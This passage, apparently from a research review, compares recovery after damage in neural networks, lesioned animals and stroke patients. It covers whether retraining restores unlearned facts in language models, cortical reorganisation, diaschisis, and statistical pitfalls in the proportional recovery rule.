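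Robertson and Murre (1999), in *Rehabilitation of brain damage*, propose three outcomes for a damaged brain circuit, depending on how many of its connections survive, and they illustrate the proposal with a neural network model:

| Loss of connections | Expected outcome |
|---|---|
| Small | The circuit recovers without special help |
| Intermediate | The circuit can recover, but only with precisely targeted input |
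| Large | The function is permanently lost, and the patient has to find another way to do the task |

For the intermediate group, they also warn against activating competing circuits, which may suppress the damaged one. In an artificial network, their small loss corresponds to an ability that returns during ordinary further training, while an intermediate loss would require retraining on well-chosen examples.

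No universal number of lost connections separates these outcomes. In Plaut's network, cutting 30% of the connections at one site caused as many errors as cutting 50% at another, and led to a worse recovery. The reading-aloud network regained most of its vocabulary after losing 60% of its hidden units, but it was retrained on the whole vocabulary. Any threshold would depend on the site of the damage and the material available for retraining.

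### From small networks to large ones

Hinton and Plaut's network had about 2,100 weights, including biases, and the model that Deeb and Roger tested had roughly four million times as many. The basic effect also appears in the larger model, where retraining on some unlearned facts brought back others. The small networks are less useful for predicting how much of what was removed will return.

Stone and Jupp's formula predicts little transfer when a network has far more weights than associations to relearn. Large models retrained on a few hundred facts fit this description, yet they often show strong transfer. The formula assumes random inputs and random damage, and neither assumption fits unlearning. Texts share many features, so the weight changes from training on different texts overlap much more than those from random inputs would. The damage isn't random either, because unlearning methods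 train on the unwanted text. In a linear unit, this would shift the weights only along the inputs to be forgotten, and retraining on similar inputs could easily shift them back.

Stone and Jupp also acknowledge that results for linear networks may not apply to all nonlinear ones. The linear analysis is most plausible for light edits, which leave the weights close to their original values, and much less plausible after someone deletes whole layers or experts. Hinton and Plaut note that networks tend to use different units for unrelated items after enough training. This would reduce transfer between unrelated subjects in a model that has trained for a long time.

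Plaut's explanation may carry over better, because it depends on the task the damaged part performs, not the size of the network. It also suggests a way to interpret Deeb and Roger's results. If unlearning had destroyed the separate links between events and years, retraining on some of them should not have restored the rest. It did, which suggests that the edit damaged a more structured step that many facts share, such as the retrieval route that Song and colleagues proposed. By the same reasoning, if an edit did remove the links, retraining on some facts should do little to restore the others. But the evidence for Plaut's explanation comes from a network that had learned 40 words, and it is often unclear which mapping a given component of a language model performs.

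The geometry also makes it less surprising that audits could forecast recovery for whole models but not for single facts. In the linear unit, one input got worse even though it overlapped with the retrained one, because its result depended on the exact direction of the damage. Developers know that direction for their own edits because they have the weights from before and after. In principle, they could estimate how a little retraining would affect each fact, but they would have to guess what text someone else would retrain on, and the estimate would become less reliable as the weights moved further.

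## Lesion experiments in animals

Plaut chose where to cut a simulated network and how much to remove, then compared how well it recovered. Researchers can do much the same with animals. In mice they often use photothrombosis, in which they inject a light-sensitive dye into the blood and shine a laser on a chosen patch of cortex, the brain's outer layer. The light makes blood clot in the vessels there, and the tissue dies. This causes a small stroke in roughly the same place in every animal, and researchers can record brain activity and behaviour before and after it.

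### The size of the damage

In *Early changes in spatiotemporal dynamics of remapped circuits and global networks* (2024), Bowen, Lee and colleagues used laser beams 1 mm and 2 mm wide to cause strokes of two sizes in mice, in the area of the cortex that responds to touch on the right forepaw. They imaged activity across the cortex while stimulating each paw. They also filmed the mice rearing up inside a cylinder to see how much the animals favoured the unaffected paw when touching the wall.

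| | Smaller strokes | Larger strokes |
|---|---|---|
| Mice | 10 | 11 |
| Average volume of dead tissue | 1.9 mm³ | 7.5 mm³ (7 mice measured) |
| Response to the affected paw after 4 weeks | In or near the original area | Weaker in the damaged hemisphere, stronger in the opposite one |
| Response to the unaffected paw after 4 weeks | No significant change | Larger in the undamaged hemisphere |

Bowen and colleagues studied mice after a stroke. The more a mouse's response to the affected paw grew across the cortex between the first and fourth weeks, the less well it had recovered use of that paw by the eighth. This held after they adjusted for the size of the stroke.

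A small difference in stroke size separated the two patterns. The opposite hemisphere did not respond to the affected paw in mice whose strokes covered 0.8 mm² or less of the cortex, as estimated from imaging, but it did in mice with strokes of 1 mm² or more. The mice with larger strokes also seemed to have lost the whole forepaw area, though Bowen and colleagues did not measure this. The pattern may therefore depend on whether any of the forepaw area survives.

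Bowen and colleagues suggest that the widespread responses were harmful, but they could instead be a sign of worse damage. *Homotopic contralesional excitation suppresses spontaneous circuit repair and global network reconnections* gives some support to the view that they were harmful. After mice had a stroke in the forepaw area, researchers excited the matching area in the opposite hemisphere. By the fourth week, 80% of the untreated mice again had a detectable response to the affected paw, compared with 67% of the stimulated mice. The untreated mice's responses were about normal in strength but covered a smaller area. On average, the stimulated group's responses were 60% weaker than before the stroke and covered 87% less cortex. Activity in the opposite hemisphere can therefore hold back recovery near a lesion, at least when researchers impose it.

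Other experiments found that lesion size mattered less over time. *Lesion Size- and Location-Dependent Recruitment of Contralesional Thalamus and Motor Cortex* (Aswendt, Pallast et al., 2020) compared two groups of mice after a stroke. At four weeks, the lesions in one group were 2.5 times as large in area as those in the other. Three days after the stroke, the mice with larger lesions slipped more on a rotating beam, missed more steps on a grid and dragged the affected paw more. These differences shrank over the following weeks, and by the fourth week none was statistically significant.

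Aswendt and colleagues also take a more favourable view of the opposite hemisphere. In mice with large strokes, its connections to the damaged side weakened at first but returned to normal by the fourth week, which they interpret as helping recovery. They estimated the density of nerve fibres from brain scans, whereas Bowen and colleagues measured activity, so the two results may not conflict. Neither group blocked the opposite hemisphere to see how this affected recovery.

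Stroke size was also hard to separate from location. In Aswendt and colleagues' mice, the larger strokes covered an average of 77% of the primary motor area after a week, while the smaller ones covered 2.5%.

### Whether another route survives

An animal may recover from the loss of one area because a second area can produce the same behaviour. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion techniques, gives the example of the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. Permanently destroying either one impairs eye movements only temporarily, but destroying both causes a lasting deficit. GPT-2's name movers and their backups show a similar pattern, except that the backups compensate immediately.

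Recovery may depend on a surviving route far from the damage. *Identifying the role of the reticulospinal tract for strength and motor recovery*, a review, describes macaques with severe damage to the part of the motor cortex that controls the elbow. With intensive training, they could reach again within a few weeks, and after 16 weeks their reaching times were comparable to those before the injury. A region of the brainstem had greater output to the affected arm, while the elbow area never reappeared in the damaged motor cortex and the opposite motor cortex changed little. To show that the brainstem region caused the recovery, researchers would have to disable it and see whether the monkeys could no longer reach.

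### Training and the monkey hand map

Researchers can map the motor cortex by passing a weak current through many points and noting which part of the body moves. Nudo and colleagues did this in squirrel monkeys before a small stroke in the hand area and again a few months later. In the tissue around the stroke, the area controlling the fingers had shrunk, while areas controlling parts of the arm nearer the shoulder seemed to have grown. The monkeys had only temporary difficulty using the hand, even though the neighboring tissue did not take over the movements that the dead tissue had controlled.

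Hosp and Luft (2011) review lesion experiments in monkeys in *Cortical Plasticity during Motor Learning and Recovery after Ischemic Stroke*. When researchers destroyed about 30% of the finger area and gave no training, the finger map had shrunk by more than half after a month and was still 25% smaller after four months. The monkeys therefore lost more of the map than the lesion destroyed, as Nudo and colleagues (1996) note in *Neural Substrates for the Effects of Rehabilitative Training on Motor Recovery*. Restraining the good hand, so the monkeys had to train the affected one, prevented this further loss.

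Training had to begin early to protect the hand map. Barbay, Plautz and colleagues (2006), in *Behavioral and neurophysiological effects of delayed training following a small ischemic infarct*, waited a month after a stroke before training five monkeys. By then the hand map had shrunk, and training did not restore it. The monkeys still regained their skill about as well as monkeys trained soon after a stroke in an earlier experiment.

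| Training after the stroke | Remaining hand map | Hand skill |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shrank | Similar deficits to trained monkeys |
| Early | Preserved | Recovered |
| After one month | Shrank and stayed small | Recovered about as well as with early training |

The size of the map thus predicted the monkeys' abilities poorly. The comparisons involve few animals and span separate experiments, so they could easily miss a moderate benefit of early training. Stimulating the motor cortex of the monkeys trained late also more often produced several normally independent movements at once, so these monkeys may have regained the skill in a different way.

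Hosp and Luft report that rats trained daily to reach for food after a stroke recovered better than untrained rats, and that early training helped most. They attribute the different effect of training in monkeys to lesion size and how researchers tested movement.

Changes in the brain after a stroke may explain why the timing of training matters. Within a day of a stroke in mice, the surrounding tissue loses 38% of its dendritic spines, the small outgrowths where neurons receive signals. Neurons then form and remove spines unusually fast for about six weeks, and training during this period may influence which connections last. The cortex can still reorganize later. In *Post infarct cortical plasticity and behavioral recovery* (2003), monkeys with long-standing deficits received training combined with electrical stimulation of the cortex, and large new hand areas emerged, mostly under the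 electrode.

The size of the lesion also affects distant areas. When researchers destroyed more than half of the hand area, the hand map in the ventral premotor cortex, a connected region, grew over the next three months. After smaller lesions, which caused only mild deficits, the map shrank.

### Testing whether neurons take on a new whisker

A map can change even if no neuron takes on a new function. Zeiger, Marosi and colleagues (2021), in *Barrel cortex plasticity after photothrombotic stroke involves potentiating responses of pre-existing circuits*, therefore examined individual neurons in mice. Each whisker sends signals mainly to its own cluster of cortical neurons, called a barrel, but some neurons in each barrel respond to neighbouring whiskers. The researchers destroyed the barrel for one whisker, C1, and expected more neurons in the surrounding barrels to start responding to that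 whisker.

They looked for such neurons in three ways. The sham mice in the table went through the same procedure without the stroke.

| Method | Stroke mice | Sham mice | Result after the stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging the whisker map from the surface | 6 | 4 | The C1 area vanished and did not return within a month |
| Recording neurons in a nearby barrel, D3 | 9 | 6 | The share responding to C1 fell from 14% to below 2% after five days, and was still below its original level after a month |
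| Labelling neurons that were active while mice explored using only the C1 whisker | 4 | 6 | After two months, stroke mice had no more labelled neurons around the lesion than sham mice |

Zeiger and colleagues then tested whether forced use would help. In another ten mice, they plucked every whisker on the affected side except C1, starting a day after the stroke and continuing for a month. Eight mice with the same kind of stroke kept their whiskers. In both groups, the share of nearby neurons responding to C1 fell at first, then returned to its original level but did not exceed it.

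Forced use made these neurons respond more reliably, strengthening a response that was already present in the surrounding tissue. Thirteen days after the stroke, responsive neurons in the plucked mice reacted to 31% of C1 stimulations, up from 23% before the stroke. In the other group, reliability stayed below its pre-stroke level until two months after the stroke.

In healthy mice, the same plucking causes neurons to switch to the remaining whisker, so the stroke seems to have prevented a change that intact cortex can make. Zeiger and colleagues suspect that increased inhibition around the lesion is the reason, but they did not test this.

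The experiment has several limits. The researchers compared the pool of responsive neurons across sessions instead of following each cell, so the share of responsive neurons could stay stable even if some gained a response while others lost it. They recorded from lightly anaesthetised mice, although the labelling experiment used awake ones. They also did not measure how well the mice could use the whisker, so the results cannot show how much the stronger responses helped.

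Bandet and Winship (2024), in *Aberrant cortical activity, functional connectivity, and neural assembly architecture after photothrombotic stroke*, found that eight weeks after a stroke in the forelimb area, the forelimb map in anaesthetised mice had shifted into nearby tissue. But when the mice were awake, neurons in that region fired at much the same rate as before the stroke, and their activity was about as strongly correlated. The two measurements are not directly comparable, because the researchers stimulated the limb when the mice were anaesthetised and let them move freely when they were awake. Still, the study gives a further reason for caution about maps, because a large shift in the map did not mean that the neurons there had changed much in everyday activity.

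### The dispute over reorganisation

In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), Makin and Krakauer use the whisker experiment to argue that damaged brains strengthen capacities they already have and do not assign new functions to surviving tissue. They would call a change reorganisation only if it met three criteria:

1. An area receives a new input or, in motor cortex, produces a new output.
2. It performs a computation that the same area does not perform in a normal animal.
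3. Both changes contribute to behaviour.

The whisker experiment fails the first criterion because some neurons around the lesion already responded to C1.

Makin and Krakauer argue that many apparent reorganisations come from the way researchers draw maps. A map usually assigns each point to whichever input produces the strongest response. In a hypothetical example, a point responds with strength 10 to the thumb and 4 to the index finger, so the map labels it "thumb". If an injury removes the thumb's input, the label changes to "index finger" and that finger seems to have taken over the point, although its connection is unchanged and still produces a response of 4.

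In newborn ferrets, researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eye into the part of the thalamus that normally supplies the auditory cortex. As the ferrets grew, their auditory cortex developed patches of neurons that responded to lines at particular angles, like those in the visual cortex. The ferrets could also use this pathway to tell lights from sounds, but they lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

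Makin and Krakauer accept that the auditory cortex received a new input and helped to produce the behaviour, but they point out that the ferrets only had to detect a light, which does not require neurons that distinguish angles. The experiment therefore did not show that the new computation was useful. The experimenters also suggested that different sensory areas may perform similar operations on whatever input they receive.

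Winship and Murphy, however, reported in 2008 that some neurons near a stroke in the limb area of mice responded to a wider range of inputs than neurons in uninjured mice. Zeiger and colleagues call this perhaps the best evidence for remapping, but note that its measurements before and after the stroke came from different mice. They also acknowledge that the limb area might behave differently from the whisker area.

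Ramanathan and colleagues (2006) stimulated points in rats' motor cortex for half a second, long enough to produce complex movements involving several joints. After an injury and training, the rats that recovered best tended to be those in which stimulation could again produce the movements that the injury had disrupted. This suggests that some changes in the motor map matter for recovery, even though the overall size of the hand map predicted little in monkeys. But the result is a correlation, and it doesn't show whether the surviving tissue had some capacity for these movements before the injury.

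The same question remains open for the large new hand areas that appeared after electrical stimulation in monkeys. To answer it, researchers would need to check neurons for weak responses before the damage and then follow the same neurons afterwards.

Makin and Krakauer argue that surviving tissue can mostly only strengthen what it already does weakly. If so, researchers could look for tissue likely to take over a lost function before any damage occurs. This makes the claim more useful for predicting recovery than their broader conclusion that reorganisation as a distinct process does not exist at any age. The narrower claim also has better support, since one failure to find reorganisation in whisker cortex cannot rule it out everywhere.

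### Sudden and lasting loss

An animal's performance just after it loses a brain area can make that area seem more necessary than it is. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) compared temporary silencing with permanent lesions. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and each rat learned to do this with its own precise sequence of movements. Earlier work had shown that rats could still do this when tested five to ten days after losing their motor cortex.

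Yet when Otchy and colleagues silenced a much smaller part of the motor cortex with a drug, all five rats performed far worse. They later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats. Ten days later, the rat performed the task as well as before, without practising in between. Briefly stimulating the motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill in five other rats.

Experiments in zebra finches gave a similar result. A small brain area called Nif sends signals to HVC, which controls the timing of the bird's song. Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. When the birds started singing again two days later, their songs sounded much as they had before. But when the researchers temporarily silenced Nif in five other birds, the songs became variable and unstructured, like those of young birds just starting to learn. Birds without HVC sing in a similar way,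 which suggested that silencing Nif had disrupted HVC.

To see what happened during those two days, the researchers recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of it, HVC's activity dropped sharply and some songs were badly degraded. HVC's background activity recovered over the following hours. The songs were back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during singing had returned to its usual pattern by the third. Lesions that destroyed more of Nif caused a larger initial change in HVC's activity, so the change was probably due to the loss of Nif's signals rather than the electric current used to make the lesion.

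Otchy and colleagues attribute the recovery to homeostasis, the tendency of neurons to return to their usual level of activity. They simulated HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons triggers the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons no longer received enough signal to fire, so activity travelled slowly and often stopped before the end. When the simulated neurons adjusted to become easier to trigger, the chain worked again. The model predicted that birds would at first sing more slowly and break off early, and they did. The researchers acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

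Until HVC adjusted, it needed input from Nif to function normally, but Nif was not supplying the song itself. This kind of recovery therefore does not require another area to take over the lost area's work. HVC's temporary failure is an example of diaschisis.

Not every brief disturbance has this effect. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports no significant change in song when researchers used light to disturb Nif's connections in HVC for 200 milliseconds while four birds sang. The pulses may have been too brief or too weak to disrupt HVC the way silencing all of Nif does.

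When an animal is tested matters as much for predicting recovery as the size of its deficit. An animal tested within hours may fail because other brain areas have not yet adjusted, and one tested only after weeks of practice may have learned a new way to do the task. Otchy and colleagues avoided the problem of new learning by using skills that the animals could not practise by accident and by checking that the original movements had returned.

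### Other effects of a lesion

Because the researchers chose which animals to injure and where, they can be fairly confident that the lesions caused the deficits. The same applies to treatments. Both groups in Zeiger and colleagues' comparison had the same kind of stroke, so the comparison shows that forced use made neurons respond more reliably. It is harder to tell which effect of a lesion determines how well an animal recovers, because a stroke does more than remove tissue.

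Some early improvement after a stroke may come from swelling going down, without any compensation by other tissue. In Aswendt and colleagues' brain scans of mice, the apparent volume of the lesion fell by a factor of 1.7 in the large-stroke group and 4.3 in the small-stroke group between the first day and the seventh. Damage can also spread. In the mice with large strokes, Aswendt and colleagues found signs of degeneration in the part of the thalamus connected to the injured cortex, and its connections to the cortex had thinned by the fourth week.

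A stroke can also make the surrounding brain less able to change. *Influence of Inflammation on Poststroke Plasticity* describes rats that had a stroke next to the whisker cortex, which then no longer adapted normally to the loss of whiskers. In mice, a stroke outside the visual cortex prevented changes that normally result from altered visual experience. The stroke's effect on nearby tissue may therefore explain the lack of remapping in Zeiger and colleagues' mice, and the same cortex might adapt better after a removal that disturbed nearby tissue less.

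Lesion methods differ in their side effects. Photothrombosis blocks blood vessels. An electric current destroys both neurons and the nerve fibres passing between them, while some toxins kill neurons but mostly spare those fibres. Two lesions of the same size in the same place can therefore disconnect different areas, so a threshold found with one method, such as the 0.8 to 1 mm² in Bowen and colleagues' mice, may not hold for another.

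The choice of animals also affects the results. Bowen and colleagues excluded mice that died before the eighth week and those whose response to paw stimulation had almost vanished a week after the stroke, so their forecasts of recovery may not hold for the most severely injured mice.

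## Studies of human patients

Researchers can test stroke patients on language, memory and skilled movement and follow them for months or years, though they cannot choose which part of the brain a stroke damages. Most patients improve in the weeks after a stroke, and researchers have long tried to predict by how much.

### Diaschisis

Some early improvement may come from intact regions returning to normal, as the song area HVC did in zebra finches. In 1875, Brown-Séquard suggested that brain damage causes part of the resulting deficit by affecting distant areas. Von Monakow developed this into the idea of diaschisis. Carrera and Tononi (2014), in *Diaschisis*, list four elements in von Monakow's 1914 definition: a lesion in one place, a loss of excitability in another, a broken connection between the two, and a gradual return to normal. According to *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical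 Ipsilateral Hemiparesis in a Patient*, von Monakow regarded this recovery as a passive process that could work better in younger patients.

Carrera and Tononi extend the term to several kinds of distant change:

| Type of diaschisis | What changes away from the lesion |
|---|---|
| At rest | A region uses less energy while the patient is doing nothing in particular |
| Functional | A region responds abnormally when a task or stimulus activates it |
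| Connectional | Two regions of a network influence each other more or less strongly than before |
| Connectomal | The organisation of the brain's connections as a whole changes |

Positron emission tomography (PET) can measure a region's energy use with a radioactive tracer. Many other scans measure blood flow as a proxy for activity, but the two do not always fall together. In rats with a stroke in the cortex, energy use fell in two deeper regions on the same side, but the fall in blood flow there was not statistically significant. A scan of blood flow alone could therefore miss some diaschisis.

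*Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke* pooled 66 studies of 3,021 patients and found diaschisis in 53% of them. The figure ranged from 28% with one type of blood-flow scan to 67% with another, and was 58% with PET. The review attributes most of this variation to the imaging method, but the methods were also used on different patients. For example, all three studies using the method that gave 28% scanned people in the first week after a stroke, while most PET studies scanned them later.

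### Does its fading explain early recovery?

Early studies gave little evidence that diaschisis causes patients' symptoms. The most studied form is crossed cerebellar diaschisis, in which a stroke on one side of the brain reduces activity in the opposite half of the cerebellum. Carrera and Tononi report that researchers have found no definite effect on patients' behaviour. In some patients, energy use in the undamaged hemisphere did not fall until days or weeks after the stroke, when their symptoms were already improving. If diaschisis had caused those symptoms, they should have worsened as energy use fell.

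Diaschisis explains more of a patient's deficits when the damage is below the cortex. One patient lost the ability to form or retrieve memories after a small stroke in the thalamus, and PET showed reduced energy use in a connected part of the cortex. Patients like this can resemble people with damage to the cortex.

Changes in connectivity follow recovery more closely. Researchers usually measure connectivity by how strongly activity in two regions rises and falls together. *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis* (Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure, 2022) describes patients who ignored one side of space after a stroke. The symptom was worse in patients with weaker connectivity between matching attention regions in the two hemispheres, and this connectivity had returned to normal after six months. In a larger study, connectivity strongly predicted the recovery of memory and language,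 whereas the site of the lesion better predicted problems with vision and movement.

However, these are correlations, and the return of a normal pattern could result from recovery or from compensation elsewhere. Carrera and Tononi count a distant change as diaschisis only if it correlates with behaviour and tends to return to normal, so a link between diaschisis and recovery is partly true by definition. *Diaschisis as Cerebello-Cortical Loop Dysfunction in Acute Ischemic Stroke* warns against treating different forms of diaschisis as if they had the same mechanism.

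Stroke patients can improve even when some changes far from the lesion remain. Cortese, Cacciante and colleagues (2021), in *Cortical Thickness of Brain Areas Beyond Stroke Lesions and Sensory-Motor Recovery*, reviewed 12 small studies and found that cortex connected to a lesion often becomes thinner. In one study of 18 patients, this thinning was still present after a year but was unrelated to how well they were doing. In another, of ten patients, connected areas shrank while symptoms improved.

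### The 70% rule

The proportional recovery rule is a much simpler forecast. It holds that most patients regain about 70% of the movement they lost, usually within three to six months. Researchers score arm movement on the Fugl-Meyer scale, from 0 to 66, where 66 is normal:

expected recovery = 0.7 × (66 − first score)

A patient who first scores 26 has lost 40 points and should regain 28, finishing at 54.

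Five studies published from 2015 onwards supported the rule, and the evidence soon covered more than 500 patients in several countries. Many reports found that first scores accounted for 80% to 90% of the variation in recovery. Winters and colleagues reported 94% for 146 patients, after excluding 65 "non-fitters" who had recovered less than the rule predicts. Taken at face value, these figures implied that doctors could forecast most patients' recovery almost perfectly within two weeks of a stroke, and that therapy would make little difference.

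Hope, Friston and colleagues (2018), in *Recovery after stroke*, showed that such figures can arise even if the first score says nothing about the final one. Consider four invented patients:

| Patient (hypothetical) | First score | Final score | Initial loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 46 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 60 | 46 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 26 | 0 |
| D | 40 | 60 | 26 | 20 |

Patients who start at 20 and patients who start at 40 both finish at 50 on average, yet the correlation between initial loss and recovery is 0.71. Loss is 66 minus the first score, and recovery is the final score minus the first score, so anything that lowers the first score, including a bad day or a measurement error, increases both.

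A limit at the top of the scale can produce an even stronger fit. Suppose every patient gains 33 points, whatever their initial loss, but nobody can score above 66:

| First score (hypothetical) | Final score | Initial loss | Recovery | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43 | 56 | 33 | 59% |
| 30 | 63 | 36 | 33 | 92% |
| 40 | 66 | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| 50 | 66 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 60 | 66 | 6 | 6 | 100% |

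The correlation between loss and recovery is now 0.90. Researchers often fit the rule with a straight line through zero, which here has a slope of 0.74. None of these patients recovered by a fixed proportion, yet their results would seem to confirm the 70% rule.

Hope and colleagues simulated the same process with 1,000 patients at a time and also obtained a correlation of 0.90. They then shuffled the final scores so that each patient received someone else's, and the correlation fell only to 0.88.

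The general relation is

correlation of loss with recovery = (1 − vr) ÷ √(1 + v² − 2vr)

where r is the correlation between first and final scores, and v is the spread (standard deviation) of the final scores divided by the spread of the first scores. When v is small, the result is close to 1 whatever r is. Hope and colleagues estimated v at 0.158 for the patients of Winters and colleagues. At that value, the formula gives a correlation at least as strong as the reported 0.97 even if first scores are useless for predicting final ones.

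Excluding non-fitters makes the problem worse. In one study of 30 patients, the correlation between loss and recovery was 0.49. When the researchers removed seven non-fitters, it rose to 0.95, which made recovery look far more predictable. But the correlation between first and final scores fell from 0.80 to 0.75, so the patients' final condition had become slightly less predictable.

### The defenders' reply

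Hope and colleagues claimed only that the evidence for the rule was weaker than it looked, not that the rule was false. In *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* (2022), Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues accept that the correlation between loss and recovery is a poor measure but argue that the rule holds up under better tests.

They first point out that if the first and final scores differ only by chance, the final scores should vary as much as the first, as they do for patients A to D. In three real groups of patients who recovered, the variance of the final scores was only 7% to 39% of the variance of the first scores, so something had brought the patients' scores closer together. The first and final scores were also correlated, with coefficients between 0.59 and 0.75.

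A ceiling on scores could produce both results, so Goldsmith and colleagues compared the rule with other models. They fitted each model to some of the patients and used it to predict the final scores of the rest. The rule predicted scores more accurately than a model in which everyone gains the same amount up to a ceiling, and more flexible curves were no more accurate than the rule. This is good evidence against the simplest alternative, at least in these three groups. In a more mildly affected group studied by other researchers, more than half of the patients reached the maximum score, which makes the models hard to tell apart.

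The reply also shows that the original figures overstated the accuracy of the forecasts. The rule accounted for 55%, 35% and 56% of the variation in final scores in the three groups. The 35% comes from data collected by Winters and colleagues, who had reported that the rule accounted for 94% of the variation in recovery.

Those percentages also leave out the patients who did not recover, and a doctor making a forecast does not know who they will be. Sorting patients after their outcomes are known can itself make the rule appear. If final scores fall at random between each patient's first score and the maximum, using software to divide the patients into two clusters often produces a group that seems to have regained about 75% of what it had lost. Goldsmith and colleagues respond that the clusters in one real group of patients were much tighter than random recovery would produce.

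The proportion also varies. *Is the proportional recovery rule applicable to the lower limb* gives a range of 60% to 97% across arm movement, speech and awareness of space. The rule is still in use. *Enhancing upper limb motor recovery prediction after acute stroke using EEG* takes it as the baseline for a newer forecasting model, and *Predictive value of motor-evoked potentials for upper limb functional outcomes* suggests that dividing recovery by the initial loss accounts for the ceiling. This is doubtful because every patient in the second invented table gained the same amount unless the ceiling limited the gain, yet the share regained ranged from 59% to 100%.

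### The same mistake with edited models

Anyone who forecasts a network's recovery from the size of its initial loss can make the same mistake. Suppose a model scores 80% on a test, and three different edits lower this to 30%, 45% and 60%. After retraining, the three edited models score 75%, 74% and 75%. They lost 50, 35 and 20 points and regained 45, 29 and 15, so the correlation between loss and recovery is above 0.99. But the size of the loss did not predict the final scores, which are what matter for safety.

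Guessing sets a floor on an edited model's test score, and the original model's score often acts as a ceiling. Retraining that restores most of the ability will therefore tend to produce a near-perfect "law" of proportional recovery. Researchers can avoid this by predicting the retrained model's score and checking the prediction on edits not used to fit it, or by measuring excess recovery, which ignores the edited model's score before retraining.

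### Lesion location and surviving connections

Whether the corticospinal tract, which carries signals from the cortex to the spinal cord, survives is often a better guide to the recovery of arm movement than the initial loss. Doctors test the tract by applying a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex and checking whether muscles in the weak arm or hand respond. *Enhancing spontaneous recovery after stroke* (Byblow, Shanks and colleagues, 2026) reports that the absence of a response predicts a poor outcome very accurately. Some patients with severe weakness do respond, and they may recover well despite their low initial scores.

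However, a response does not guarantee recovery. Byblow and colleagues analysed 108 patients whose tests had indicated a working tract, and 14 of them still fell into the group that recovered little. The test also covers only one pathway and one kind of ability. Connectivity gives better forecasts of memory and language, which suggests that abilities spread across many regions depend less on any single site.

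### Extra therapy at different times

Animal experiments suggested that training works best soon after a stroke. *Critical Period After Stroke Study (CPASS)* (Dromerick, Geed et al., 2021) tested this in 72 patients, using a randomised procedure to assign them to four similar groups. Everyone received standard care, and three groups also received 20 hours of intensive arm training, starting at different times. The researchers measured arm function over a year with the Action Research Arm Test, which is scored from 0 to 57.

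| Start of extra training | Patients | Extra improvement over controls, with standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 16 | 5.25 ± 2.59 points | 0.043 |
| After 2–3 months | 17 | 6.87 ± 2.63 points | 0.009 |
| After 6 months or more | 20 | 2.41 ± 2.25 points | 0.29 |
| No extra training (controls) | 19 | – | – |

Only the group that started training after two to three months gained more than 5.7 points, the smallest difference that patients are thought to notice. The trial's protocol, *Critical periods after stroke study*, had instead predicted that the earliest training would help most.

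The trial supports a benefit from training in the first few months. Dromerick and colleagues call the result strong evidence for a sensitive period, but it is weaker evidence of when that period begins or ends. The two earlier groups differed by only 1.6 points, well within the uncertainty. The latest group's gain was not statistically significant, but this does not show that it was smaller than the other groups' gains, and the published comparisons are all with the controls. In an earlier trial, EXCITE, patients who waited a year for intensive therapy eventually improved as much as those who had received it after three to nine months. That therapy was more intensive, so the dose may matter as well as the timing.

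Byblow and colleagues tried starting earlier still. They gave 64 patients extra arm therapy for three weeks, beginning within two weeks of the stroke. Half played a video game controlled by arm movements, and half did conventional exercises. The two groups recovered equally well. The researchers then compared 54 patients who had completed the programme with 54 similar patients from earlier studies at the same hospital:

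| | Extra therapy | Usual care only |
|---|---|---|
| Average active arm therapy | 902 minutes | 249 minutes |
| Average gain on the Fugl-Meyer scale after 3 months | 20.9 points | 21.9 points |

More than three times as much therapy made no measurable difference. Much of the early recovery therefore probably happens without extra practice, although the comparison with earlier patients was not randomised. The trial recruited only about half the planned number of patients, so it could have missed a modest difference between the two kinds of therapy. Because of fatigue and weakness, patients were active for only about half of each 90-minute session, which limited the dose.

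The two trials need not conflict. Dromerick and colleagues followed patients for a year and measured what they could do with the arm, even if they used new movements to compensate for a weakness. The comparison of Fugl-Meyer scores covered three months and measured the weakness itself.

### Slow and sudden damage

Damage that builds up slowly often seems to cause less disability than sudden damage. Desmurget, Bonnetblanc and Duffau (2007), in *Contrasting acute and slow-growing lesions*, compared strokes with low-grade gliomas, brain tumours that usually grow over years. Patients with these tumours often have few obvious deficits, even when the tumour invades an area where a stroke would cause severe and lasting loss. Many also recover well after surgeons remove the invaded area. Desmurget and colleagues argue that slow growth gives other parts of the brain time to compensate.

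Gliomas and strokes also differ in ways other than speed. A glioma spreads among living neurons, so an invaded area may still be working, whereas a stroke kills tissue. Surgeons often stimulate the brain during an operation to find areas the patient still needs, and leave those in place. Glioma patients also tend to be younger than stroke patients and to have healthier blood vessels. To test the effect of speed alone, researchers would need to remove the same tissue in one step from some subjects and in several steps from others. They can do this with animals and networks but not with people.

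### Age at injury

Children sometimes recover abilities that adults would lose for good. Newport and colleagues (2022), in *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke*, studied young people who had a left-hemisphere stroke around the time of birth. Adults usually depend on that hemisphere for language, but these young people had developed good language in matching areas of the right hemisphere.

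Early damage can also be worse than later damage. In *Childhood brain insult* (2009), Anderson and colleagues found that children injured before the age of two had broad cognitive deficits, while those injured later were closer to normal. A young brain may be able to develop language in an unusual place, but early damage can also disrupt abilities that the child has yet to learn. Injuries at different ages also tend to have different causes and affect different amounts of tissue, which makes the effect of age hard to isolate.

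Among adults, age seems to matter less for the first months of arm recovery. In Byblow and colleagues' trial, age did not help explain recovery once they had accounted for other measurements.

### What patient cohorts cannot separate

Most forecasts come from observational cohorts, in which researchers follow patients without deciding who has which injury or treatment. A large stroke is more likely than a small one to cut an important pathway, disturb distant regions and cause a severe initial deficit. If patients with large strokes recover poorly, any of these could be the reason. Statistical adjustment helps only with factors that researchers have measured, and only if the patients include enough exceptions, such as people with large strokes and an intact corticospinal tract.

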